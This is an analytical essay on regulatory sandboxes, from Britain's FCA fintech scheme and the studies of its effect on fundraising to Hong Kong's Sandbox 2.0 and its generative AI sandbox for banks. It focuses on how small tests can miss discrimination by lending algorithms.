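# Regulatory sandboxes for algorithms: from fintech testing to AI oversight, and the fairness safeguards they contain

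## What a regulatory sandbox is and what fairness means inside one

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test an innovation under agreed conditions and supervision. A firm tries a new product on real customers, usually a small number, while officials watch, advise and sometimes relax a rule. Financial regulators built the first sandboxes for fintech (new technology for financial services and the firms that supply it). They took the name from software, where programmers run untested code in a closed environment so that it cannot damage the rest of the system. *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank on data policy, traces the regulators' schemes to that practice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat their customers, announced the idea in 2015 and opened its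 sandbox in 2016. Other countries copied it, first for finance and later for self-driving vehicles, legal services and artificial intelligence.

Writers disagree about how far relaxing rules is part of the definition of a regulatory sandbox. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators, and law professor Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a critical review of the first decade, both treat temporary relief from rules as a typical element. The FCA, however, tells applicants that its sandbox exempts nobody and that a firm must get permission before it carries out a regulated activity. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition. In practice the label covers everything from free advice to the suspension of a law, so the public can tell very little from the name about which protections still apply.

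### From application to exit

The FCA's procedure illustrates the usual sequence. A firm applies online and has to persuade officials that its product is genuinely new, would benefit consumers, and needs a regulator's involvement. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the sandbox team screens each application within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then takes eight to twelve weeks to assess those that pass. A firm that fails the screening gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. The FCA takes applications all year, while some other regulators admit firms in batches called cohorts.

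An accepted firm has about four weeks with a case officer to prepare the test. The central document is the sandbox plan, in which the firm and the regulator agree on the aims, methods, limits and safeguards. The OECD wants the plan to state what the firm will test and why, who is responsible for what, which data the firm will collect, what would count as success, and how to wind the test down if it goes wrong. It also lists anti-discrimination among the rights the plan should cover. Jeník and Duff (2020), in *How to Build a Regulatory Sandbox*, a guide for financial regulators, suggest as a rule of thumb that once the firm has carried out the test as written, the regulator should be able to decide what happens next.

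Whether a sandbox test can detect unfair treatment depends on what its plan measures. Jeník and Duff describe a Taiwanese bank that tested credit scores built from mobile phone data. The bank tracked the number of applications and approvals, the time customer checks took, the model's accuracy and the default rate. These are sensible measures of whether the product works, but none compares groups of applicants, so a regulator could not tell from these figures alone whether the model treated women or an ethnic minority worse.

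The firm and the regulator then agree on the legal basis for the test. The mildest help is guidance, which does not change what the rules require. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page describes an "informal steer", which is the FCA's view of the legal implications of an early idea. The firm follows it at its own risk, and the FCA may change its mind. Individual guidance is more specific and explains how the FCA would interpret its rules for that test.

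A restricted authorisation is a licence that covers only the agreed test. It lets a start-up lawfully offer a regulated service on a small scale without a full licence. A waiver goes further by exempting a firm from a named rule for a set time. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules but not national or international law. Where it can offer neither individual guidance nor a waiver, it may issue a no-action letter, saying that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a described activity. The rule stays in force, and the letter covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action, lapses when the test ends, and leaves the firm liable to its customers.

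All this relief is limited to the jurisdiction of the authority that grants it. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, points out that a company with a waiver from Utah remains exposed to Californian, federal and foreign law.

A test at the FCA normally lasts around six months, though Jeník and Duff give a range of three to 36 months across sandboxes. Regulators cap the number of clients, the number or value of transactions, or the area in which the firm may operate, so that a bad product harms few people. The firm reports regularly, often weekly or monthly. The regulator can ask for more information, visit the premises or stop the test, and the firm can withdraw.

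The FCA expects a final report from the firm within three months of exit, and a firm with a restricted licence applies to have the restrictions lifted. In Bahrain, an independent auditor writes the final report. Some regulators also publish their own exit report on what was done and learned in the test, while others share their findings only within government. A successful test does not entitle the firm to launch its product. The OECD explains that the regulator may still prohibit the product, approve it under existing rules, or approve it on condition that the firm or the rules change. Rule changes are rare, and regulators usually change their guidance instead.

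### Regulatory sandboxes, technical test environments and how many there are

"Sandbox" can also mean a computing environment with data and tools for building prototypes. The FCA runs one of these too, called the Digital Sandbox, which provides data sets on an online platform to firms at an early stage of development. A firm there has no live customers to protect and needs no relief from rules, and good results are weak evidence of how a product will behave once real people depend on it. The Datasphere Initiative calls such environments "operational" sandboxes and uses "hybrid" for schemes that combine them with regulatory supervision.

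The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), which has the newest worldwide figures, lists 263 sandboxes of every kind in 93 countries as of July 2026. Of these, 90 are AI sandboxes, in 39 countries. Only 49 of the 90 are regulatory, while 23 are operational and 18 are hybrid. The 90 also include general schemes, such as Japan's, in which AI is one technology among several.

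In January 2025 the same organisation had counted 31 national AI sandboxes. Most of the increase to 90 comes from a wider search and a broader definition rather than from new schemes, since 69 of the 90 already existed at the end of 2024, according to the launch dates in the newer report.

The available figure for fintech alone dates from 2020, when the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* found 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions. The number is probably higher today, since the Datasphere Initiative's *Exploring the Sandbox Landscape in Asia* still describes financial services as the dominant focus of regulatory sandboxes worldwide.

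### Why algorithms strain the model

The procedure suits a product that stays the same after the test, but machine-learning models and the people they assess often change. The firm may retrain the model on new data, or the pool of applicants may shift, and the regulator's evidence then no longer reflects current conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that some models pass internal tests and then perform worse in the real world because their training data did not resemble the conditions of use. Generative systems can also return different outputs for the same input. When the French data protection authority worked with France Travail, the national employment service, on a generative tool for jobseekers, it recommended filters for sensitive terms and standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal data. It did not try to certify particular answers.

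A flawed lending model can also harm more people than a prejudiced loan officer, because once it leaves the sandbox it applies the same flaw to all of the lender's applicants, not just those who come to one desk. A test with a few dozen customers may include too few of the affected people for anyone to notice the flaw.

Models are also hard to inspect because they contain vast numbers of parameters and developers sometimes document the training data poorly. A regulator may therefore have to rely on the firm's own explanation. Allen sees in this reliance a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without corruption, because officials who get most of their information from industry may adopt its views. In a sandbox, they have also chosen the firm and want it to succeed. Allen recommends that the agency have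 its own technical experts and take advice from independent researchers and consumer groups.

Regulators can sometimes assess an opaque tool by checking its outputs. PolicyPal, a start-up in Singapore, had a tool that read insurance policies and pointed out gaps in coverage. According to Jeník and Duff, the regulator had an insurance professional review the same policies, found the results similar, and approved the tool. This method works when a competent person can supply the right answer. That isn't possible for a credit decision, because nobody knows at the time of application who will repay.

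### Fair to whom?

Fairness in a sandbox can concern the people the algorithm makes decisions about, the test subjects, and the competitors that were not admitted.

For people who apply for a loan, a job or a benefit, the worry is discrimination against a protected group, meaning people who share a legally protected characteristic such as race or sex. Customers in a test have a more immediate interest in not being left worse off by the experiment. The OECD expects their consent and lists dispute resolution and compensation among the measures a plan may contain. Allen doubts that such tailor-made safeguards are enough, and cites Douglas Sarro's study of Canadian sandboxes for crypto trading platforms. Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from the securities business, or after serious harm had drawn public attention.

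Applicants and test customers overlap, but a safeguard for one group can miss the other. If a lending model rejects an applicant, that person never becomes a customer, so a compensation scheme for borrowers does not help them. They may not even know that a test was under way.

Competing firms have a different complaint, that sandbox admission amounts to what Allen calls "picking winners." The chosen firm gets officials' time and perhaps a waiver, while its rivals get neither. Investors may also treat admission as an endorsement, even if the regulator doesn't intend it as one. Partly for this reason, Jeník and Duff want regulators to consider clearer guidance or a rule change, which would help every firm at once, before they set up a sandbox.

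### Measuring unequal treatment

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or model produces worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A lending model that isn't given an applicant's race can still have this effect if it uses something that differs between races, such as address. In the United States, federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims. In *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other agencies in dropping them. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association. It challenges the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to remove or narrow three protections in the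 regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Whatever the agencies do, anyone with the data can measure the gap between groups. The simplest measure is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Equal opportunity, a different standard, requires equal approval rates across groups only among people who would repay.

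The two can disagree about the same model. In this invented example, group B is the protected group, and "good payers" are applicants who would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 500 (50%) | 380 (38%) |
| Good payers among the applicants | 600 | 460 |
| Good payers approved | 450 (75%) | 345 (75%) |

The adverse impact ratio is 38% divided by 50%, or 0.76, so the model fails the four-fifths rule. But it meets the equal opportunity standard, because a good payer has the same 75% chance of approval in either group. Overall approval rates differ mainly because group B has fewer good payers.

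A lender would call this model fair because a loan does not help a borrower who cannot repay it. A critic would answer that the difference in repayment may come from past exclusion or lower pay, and that a model which reproduces it prolongs the disadvantage. Arithmetic cannot settle this dispute. Equal opportunity is also hard to test in practice, because the lender has to know who would have repaid. The table includes that information, but a real lender would never learn that 150 of the applicants it refused in group A and 115 in group B would have repaid. A six-month test also ends long before most multi-year loans do.

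### What a small test can miss

Now suppose the sandbox plan caps the test at 50 applicants per group, and the approval rates stay the same. The model approves 25 people in group A and 19 in group B. The gap is still 12 percentage points, but it is now a difference of only six people. One more approval in group B would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8 and meet the four-fifths rule.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For a gap between two approval rates *p* and *q*, with *n* people in each group, the usual approximation is

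(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*].

With 1,000 people per group, the interval runs from about 8 to 16 points, which is clear evidence of a gap. With 50 per group, it runs from about −7 to +31, so the results are compatible with a large disadvantage for group B, no gap, or a small advantage. A conventional significance test on groups of 50 would detect a true gap of this size less than one time in four. To detect it four times in five, the firm would need roughly 270 people per group.

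Equal opportunity is even harder to check because it compares only good payers. With 50 applicants per group, group A would have about 30 good payers and group B about 23, and the margin of error on the difference between their approval rates would be about 24 percentage points either way.

The cap on customer numbers protects people from a bad product, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small test is weak evidence that a model is fair. A firm can partly address this by running the model on thousands of old applications without lending to anyone. If the firm knows or can estimate which group each applicant belonged to, this gives a much more precise estimate of the approval gap. However, it cannot show whether applicants the lender refused would have repaid.

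## Britain's first fintech sandbox and the evidence on its effects

The FCA's sandbox began as a recommendation by the Government Office for Science. The Treasury then asked the FCA whether it could run one. In its November 2015 reply, the FCA argued that firms and investors were holding back because they could not tell how the rules would apply to new products. It gave no figures for finance but cited researchers' estimates that, in medical technology and pharmaceuticals, regulatory uncertainty lengthens the time to market by about a third and lowers company valuations by about 15%.

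The FCA set the sandbox four aims: to get products to market faster, to help innovators raise money, to get more products tested, and to build in consumer protection before a product reached the mass market. Allen points out that the first three mainly benefit the firms. Research has also focused more on the firms, and far more is known about how they fared than about how their customers did.

### Admission, from cohorts to an open door

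At first, the FCA tested firms on novelty, consumer benefit, need, and whether they had researched their product and the relevant rules. The first three tests still apply, but by 2017 the FCA had replaced the research test with a simpler one of whether the firm was ready to begin. The consumer-benefit test concerns consumers as a whole, so a product could pass it and still serve some groups worse than others.

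The FCA used restricted authorisation more than any of its other legal tools, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The great majority of start-ups needed it before they could test. Waivers had a much narrower scope because Britain was still in the EU and the FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law. The FCA could waive one of its own rules only if it found that compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives.

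Some firms could not get a licence even with help. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance generally failed to meet the initial requirements for insurers, however small the test. Their alternative was to sell policies that an established company underwrote. In practice, much of the early sandbox consisted of helping firms get licensed.

The FCA at first admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. As the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* recounts, it later changed to an "always open" model. The seventh and last cohort was in 2021. In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) released figures that allow a comparison of the two systems:

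| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 7 (2016 to 2021) | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

These numbers are approximate because the FCA calculated some of them by subtracting one published total from another, and some applications may still have been awaiting a decision. Its counts for the first two cohorts also differ, with 50 acceptances in the 2017 report and 55 in the 2026 figures. Still, accepting applications at any time has clearly not made it easier to get into the sandbox.

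In 2025/26, 59% of the applications the FCA declined did not show a need for support and 58% were not innovative enough, the most common reasons for refusal in its performance data page, *Theme 4*. The FCA now prioritises firms that can test in a live market and apply for authorisation within three months. FF News reported in *Support for Innovative Products and New Firms Part of New FCA Work* that the FCA also planned to give every sandbox firm an authorisation case officer from the start.

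### What protected the customers

In 2015 the FCA considered four ways to protect customers in sandbox tests. A firm could test only on customers who gave informed consent, as in a clinical trial. The FCA could agree protections case by case. Customers could keep the same rights they have with any other authorised firm. Or the firm could promise to cover all losses, including investment losses, and prove it had the money to do so.

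The FCA preferred to decide case by case, partly because consent has drawbacks. Less sophisticated customers might not understand which rights they were giving up. People who know they are in a trial may behave differently, and cautious people may refuse to join, so the results would not reflect the wider market. The FCA thought that, with strong enough safeguards, a firm might test on customers without their knowledge.

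The FCA adopted firmer rules for ordinary consumers. Under its *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, retail customers should not bear the risks of a test. They can always complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial companies, and they can turn to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the firm fails. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims. Each test has a strict cap on its size and should normally last three to six months. But the standards treat telling retail customers that they are in a sandbox test as an extra measure that "may be necessary", not a general duty.

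A waiver could weaken this protection. The FCA warned in 2015 that when it waived a rule, the compensation scheme would pay only if the firm had broken the general law, for example through negligence. It also warned that the ombudsman might take the waiver into account.

The FCA added safeguards to suit each product. One firm guaranteed to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case sales fell through. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee refunds of lost funds. In most tests of automated financial advice (robo-advice), a qualified adviser checked the algorithm's output. One firm sent customers an automated report at once but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

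Neither the default standards nor the examples in the 2017 report include a check of outcomes by protected group. Discrimination remained illegal during a test, since the FCA cannot waive equality law, but the standards did not require anyone to look for it. The adviser's review was the safeguard most likely to catch a faulty algorithm, but an adviser who reads one recommendation at a time can see only whether it suits that client. If the algorithm steers women towards lower-return investments than men with the same finances, someone would have to compare the results for the two groups to see the pattern.

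Firms in the sandbox were capable of this kind of analysis. One test, run to find out whether a savings tool worked, found that users saved significantly more than a control group of comparable customers. Another firm used facial recognition to help a financial adviser assess a client's risk profile. Error rates by sex and skin colour would have been obvious data to request. The FCA mentions the product in one sentence and gives no results.

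### The FCA's own results

The FCA's first-year figures look good. Three quarters of the 24 firms in the first cohort, or about 18, completed their tests, and around 90% of those, or about 16, planned a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that finished, or about seven, had received investment during or after the test. Most firms with a restricted authorisation went on to get a full one.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these firms would have done as well without the sandbox. Some of the FCA's "indicators of success" also measure its own effort, such as its work with firms on bespoke safeguards. Nine of the first 50 firms accepted never ran a test, some because they could not secure a partner. In its ten-year review of its innovation services, the FCA reported that only 44% of the wholesale firms it accepted, which serve other businesses rather than the public,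 had tested their product. Among firms that turn shares in investment funds into digital tokens, the proportion was 25%.

The 2017 report does not give a survival rate. The best-known figure comes from the news site AltFi, which found that 22% of participants had gone out of business, as reported in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* (Chatenay, 2021). This figure alone does not show that the sandbox failed, because young companies often close and the count does not compare sandbox firms with similar firms outside.

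### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) was the first serious attempt at such a comparison. The four economists, three of them at the Bank for International Settlements, collected data on investment deals from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. They excluded firms with incomplete records and those that belonged to large companies such as HSBC, which left 56 of the 118 firms in the first five cohorts.

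Selection is the main obstacle to showing that the sandbox itself helps firms. Firms choose to apply, and the FCA then picks those with new products and a good prospect of helping consumers. Investors like such firms too. If sandbox firms raise more money than others, the reason may be that the FCA chose firms that would have done so anyway.

The economists' first answer was to compare sandbox firms only with each other. Since the cohorts entered at different times, a firm that entered in 2016 could be set against one that the FCA would admit in 2018. Both had passed the same selection, but only one had been through the sandbox. In simplified form, they estimated

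log(1 + *capital raised*) = *β* × *entered* + *firm effect* + *quarter effect* + *error*.

*Entered* is 0 before a firm joins the sandbox and 1 from then on. The firm effect removes anything about a company that stays the same, such as a talented founder. The quarter effect removes changes that all the firms share, such as an investment boom. *β* is the remaining change in a firm's fundraising after entry, compared with firms that have not yet entered.

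The estimated increase in capital raised was about 15%, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from a base of 6.1%, which is the source of the FCA's statement that sandbox firms are "50% more likely" to raise funding. The relative gain is large, but firms would still raise no money in more than nine out of ten quarters.

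The economists also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered the sandbox, using age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's sex. They again found an increase of about 15%. Matching cannot account for qualities missing from the database, such as how good the product is, so the agreement between the two methods is more persuasive than the matching result alone.

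The cohort comparison also has a weakness, because it assumes that a firm's entry date is unrelated to its prospects at the time. In support, the economists show that early and late entrants were broadly alike and that firms did not raise unusually large sums in the year before they joined. But the FCA admits firms when they are ready to test, and a firm at that stage is probably also about to look for investors. Its fundraising could then jump just after entry even if the sandbox did nothing. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters and faded after about two years. The economists take this as a sign that admission works as a certificate of quality, but the timing fits the other explanation equally well.

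The 15% figure is also inexact because it depends partly on the unit used for capital raised. Most of the amounts were zero, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added 1 to every amount before taking logs. An increase from zero to $1 million then raises log(1 + *capital raised*) by 0.7 if the data are in millions of dollars and by 13.8 if they are in dollars. Two other statistical models, designed for data with many zeros, also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

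The economists also found that young and small companies, about which investors know least, benefited more than older or larger ones. The number of first-time investors per deal rose by at least 30%, and more of the new investors were American. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer's guidance less. The sandbox therefore seems to help both by reassuring investors and by making the rules easier to understand.

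The final version of Cornelli and colleagues' study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that sandbox entry had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting. This is better evidence on survival than AltFi's count because it includes a comparison. But it has the same timing problem, because a firm that is ready to test has already outlived many start-ups.

### A study that found no gain after entry

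Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the same five cohorts. They paired each sandbox firm with a high-growth start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox firms were stronger, with about 22 employees on average, against 11, and they raised money in 17% of quarters, against 13%. But they were no more likely to raise money after the sandbox than before. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the FCA mostly picked better companies and did little to speed them up. The results were similar when they compared sandbox firms only with each other, as Cornelli and colleagues had done.

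The samples are small, though, with 38 sandbox firms in the main fundraising analysis. The estimated change after entry was a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. That range includes the three-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found, but not a 50% rise, which would have been almost ten points for these firms because they started from a much higher rate. Together, the two studies make it fairly clear that sandbox firms attract more investment than similar firms, but it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the sandbox itself.

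Hellmann and colleagues did find signs of a wider benefit. More start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after one of its firms entered the sandbox, and more existing start-ups raised money after a year. The researchers suggest that newcomers copy solutions the FCA has already accepted. For instance, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. The evidence for a wider benefit is tentative, because the researchers tried several time lags and only some gave a significant result, and because the FCA may have favoured industries that were about to grow.

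### Allen's case against sandboxes

Hilary Allen first set out her objections in 2019 and renewed them in 2025, after the funding studies had appeared. She accepts that participants benefit, but argues that fundraising and patents are not evidence that anyone else does. She adds that many fintech products offer little beyond a pleasant app, and that some exploit the people they are supposed to include. Cornelli and colleagues partly agree, writing that their results do not prove sandboxes good for society overall and that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability.

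Allen also doubts that regulators learn much of use. Sandboxes are voluntary, and firms have no reason to join if their products already comply with the law or if they claim the law does not apply to them. The second group may be the one a regulator most needs to understand. Britain's applicants are certainly skewed towards small firms. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or its advice service in 2025 were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. Large lenders, whose models make decisions about far more people, have taken part, but they are a minority.

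Allen fears that close contact with the chosen firms will lead to regulatory capture. Her argument rests on incentives, and nobody has measured whether this has happened in Britain. The FCA's publications make her argument somewhat more plausible. *Innovation Insights* profiles firms from the FCA's schemes and reports that one of them, Amplifi, went on to raise about £2.7 million. The FCA has some reason to hope that these firms do well, because it counts their fundraising among its own results.

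Finally, she argues that regulators may not share what they learn, because each wants its own firms to succeed. She cites an attempt by the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, to run tests across borders. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and no second round followed. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose, which alone could explain the low numbers. Regulators also publish little detail, which is a more direct problem. The FCA's 2017 report does not name the firms it describes and seldom gives the size or results of a test, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

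Allen's alternative, an advice office, is cheaper than a sandbox. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance, which she cites, found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandboxes without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would need. If firms mainly value the guidance, an advice office could provide it without relaxing any rules.

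### What a live test can teach

The legal scholars Wolf-Georg Ringe and Christopher Ruof made the opposite case in *A Regulatory Sandbox for Robo Advice* (2018). They argue that when a service is new, neither the firm nor the regulator knows enough to write good rules in advance. A closely supervised test with real customers lets both learn before many people are at risk. Ringe has since extended the argument to AI. In a passage Allen quotes, he contrasts the years it takes to pass or amend a law with the speed at which a regulator can adjust a sandbox.

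Some of the FCA's early lessons support them, because officials probably could not have learned these things from a meeting. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa using a digital currency. Every transfer arrived within an hour, and the best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. Across similar tests, the FCA also saw risks, including swings in the currency's value and uncertainty about how long a transfer would take. In a robo-advice test, an experienced adviser corrected recommendations before the client received them, and the firm could then use the corrections to improve the algorithm.

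The FCA learned other lessons that did not require a live test. It found that banks were refusing to open accounts for whole categories of sandbox firms, especially those that used blockchain technology, and that start-ups struggle to meet the requirements for insurers. Both findings were useful, but firms could have reported these problems to an advice office.

Ringe and Ruof's view is therefore well supported on questions about how customers behave or how a product performs under real conditions. Allen is right about questions of legal interpretation, which seem to be the majority. Discrimination is a question of the first kind, because nobody can fully predict who will apply for a product or how an algorithm will treat them. But a regulator learns about it only if the sandbox plan calls for the relevant data and the test includes enough people. The FCA's standards did not call for that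 data.

The FCA says it uses what it learns from the sandbox in policy and supervision, but the 2017 report does not name any rule that changed as a result.

### The privilege of being chosen

Allen worries that sandboxes relax rules too much, while Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, worry that they relax rules for too few firms. In *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020), they argue that a sandbox can become a form of regulatory privilege. A rule that burdens a firm in the sandbox usually burdens its rivals too, so relief for that firm alone gives it an advantage that comes from an official's decision rather than from its customers.

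The funding research partly supports this argument. Cornelli and colleagues describe the sandbox as reassuring investors, but a competitor would see an official endorsement that it could not get. They also note that levies on regulated firms pay for the FCA's sandbox, so established companies help fund support for their challengers.

The novelty test makes the problem worse. The first firm with an idea can get a case officer and perhaps a faster route to a licence, while a second firm with the same idea may be told that it is no longer innovative. The FCA refused many applications on this ground in 2025/26, explaining that some uses of technology have become established. Refusing repeat tests makes sense if the purpose is to learn, because the FCA learns less from them, but it is harder to defend as fair treatment of competitors. The increase in start-ups that Hellmann and colleagues found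 suggests that rivals are not shut out, but it cannot show whether they compete on equal terms.

Knight and Mitchell would keep sandboxes but limit the privilege they give participants. They want regulators to admit firms broadly, under clear criteria, and to share the benefits with competitors. The FCA partly meets the first aim by publishing its criteria and accepting applications all year, although it turned away nine in ten applicants in 2025/26. Sharing the benefits increases the risk to consumers, because a cap of a few hundred customers limits the damage from a bad product only while few firms have the same relief. Extending a waiver to every competitor removes the privilege but exposes many more people to a product tested only on a small scale.

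## The Sandbox 2.0 reforms in Hong Kong and Australia

"Sandbox 2.0" is the name that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, gave to its 2017 upgrade of a sandbox it had opened the year before. The name also suits a wider group of reforms in which regulators rebuilt their first sandboxes after a few years' experience. *A Better Model for Australia's Enhanced FinTech Sandbox* (2021), by the legal scholar Anton Didenko, lists Hong Kong's version as one of several spin-offs. Another is Singapore's Sandbox Express, a faster route for a few predefined activities such as insurance broking and money transfers. Didenko calls the spread of the label "sandboxification" and warns that a regulator can easily present an existing measure as a sandbox.

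Hong Kong's reforms gave firms more contact with the regulator, while Australia's reforms let firms do more without that contact.

### Hong Kong's sandbox for banks

The HKMA launched its Fintech Supervisory Sandbox in September 2016, three months after the British original opened. It covers products that a bank intends to launch in Hong Kong, often with a technology firm. According to the HKMA's *Fintech Supervisory Sandbox (FSS)* page, the bank may try the product on a limited number of customers before fully meeting the HKMA's supervisory requirements. The banks already have licences, so they need no licensing relief. The HKMA has no complete list of the requirements it might relax and discusses them with each bank.

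In return, the bank's managers must define the scope, timing and end of the trial, monitor it closely, and add controls to make up for any requirement the bank does not fully meet. Customer safeguards generally include compensation for financial losses, a way to complain and a way to leave the trial. The bank should also choose customers who understand the risks and join voluntarily.

This is stricter than the FCA's approach to consent but, as the FCA had foreseen, volunteers are not typical customers. A model that works well for them may work less well for older customers or recent immigrants, and the trial would not reveal it.

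### From version 2.0 to version 3.1

The HKMA made three changes in version 2.0 of its sandbox in 2017. It opened a "chatroom" where banks and technology firms could get feedback early in a project. It let technology firms use the chatroom without finding a bank first. It also linked its sandbox to those of the securities and insurance regulators, so that a firm whose product spans several sectors can apply to one regulator, which then helps it deal with the others.

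The chatroom resembles the advice office that Allen recommends in place of a sandbox. It also lets technology firms put questions directly to the regulator, which they previously had to do through a bank. They still need a bank for a live trial, because the sandbox remains reserved for products that banks intend to launch. A start-up that wants to compete with the banks, rather than supply them, can therefore consult the HKMA but cannot test its product in the sandbox.

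Later versions of the sandbox added funding. Under version 3.0, launched in November 2021, a local technology firm with a partner bank can seek up to HK$1 million from a government scheme for trials of research projects. The HKMA assesses whether the project would serve its public objectives and, if so, writes a letter of support. Version 3.0 initially focused on tools against money laundering. Version 3.1, which the HKMA piloted in October 2022 and repeated in November 2024, funds products at a later stage of development. Applicants need a sponsoring bank, either a successful earlier pilot or a competition prize, and strong commercial potential. The product must also solve a problem for which the market has no existing use case.

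That last condition favours whoever has an idea first, as the FCA's novelty test does. The funding also gives the HKMA some reason to hope that the products it has supported by letter succeed. Allen worries about this kind of incentive, but there is no evidence that it has influenced the HKMA's supervision.

By the end of June 2026, the HKMA had allowed trials of 398 fintech initiatives, and banks had worked with technology firms in 281 trial cases. The HKMA says the sandbox helps firms launch better products earlier and at lower cost, but it gives no comparison with products that banks launched without it. The total is large partly because established banks can bring one product after another, so it is a poor measure of how easily a newcomer can enter the market.

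None of these upgrades added a check for unequal outcomes between protected groups. The 2016 rules gave customers the right to compensation and the right to leave a trial, and the later versions mainly benefited firms.

### Generative AI in Hong Kong's banks

In 2024 the HKMA started a separate sandbox for generative AI, which produces text or other content. It runs the sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology hub whose supercomputing centre supplies the computing power. finews.asia's *HKMA Unveils New Batch of Testers for AI Sandbox* reports that the first group, with ten banks, was selected in December 2024. Their trials ran from early 2025 to the end of October.

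The HKMA chose a larger second group of 27 uses from more than 60 proposals, judging them on innovation, technical complexity and potential value to the industry. The group involves 20 banks and 14 technology partners. The Standard's *Hong Kong to trial AI vs AI in HKMAs second sandbox* reported that the trials would start in early 2026. The planned uses include managing loan portfolios with several AI agents, giving early warnings of market risk, and simulating deepfake attacks on the banks' own systems.

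The first group's published results suggest that the systems are useful but provide much less information about fairness. Marketing-Interactive reported that 86% of users rated the systems positively and that users found more than 70% of the AI's credit assessments useful. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), a summary by the law firm Timothy Loh LLP, reports efficiency gains of 30% to 80% in risk management and customer service.

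Users can find a credit assessment useful even if it is inaccurate. A loan officer may like a clear, well-organised summary that leaves out something important, and trials of less than a year end too early for most repayments to show whether the judgement was sound. The figure also means that users did not find up to 30% of the assessments useful, which is a good reason to have a person review the tool's output before the lending decision. But human review protects applicants only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the AI, and an approval rating from users does not measure how often they disagreed.

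On accuracy, the HKMA's report (2025) focuses on hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. It says banks identified and verified several practical ways to reduce it. Carmen Chu, the HKMA's head of banking supervision, has advised banks not to rely on public benchmarks. Charltons' *HKMA and Cyberport Launch Second Cohort of GenAI Sandbox* reports her view that banks need their own measures, such as whether an answer is complete, fits its context and stays consistent over time. For tools that customers use directly, she wants monitoring to continue after launch, which would catch changes that a short test misses.

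The work on bias mostly concerned data. According to Fintech News Hong Kong's summary of the report, banks combined public and proprietary sources to cover different products, languages and types of customer. One bank used a program to collect all the text on its public website. Varied data should help a chatbot answer a wider range of customers, but it does not show that a credit tool treats them equally. To show that, a bank would have to compare outcomes between groups. It could also give the system the same loan file several times, changing only the applicant's name or sex, and see whether the assessment changes. The headline results include no such comparison.

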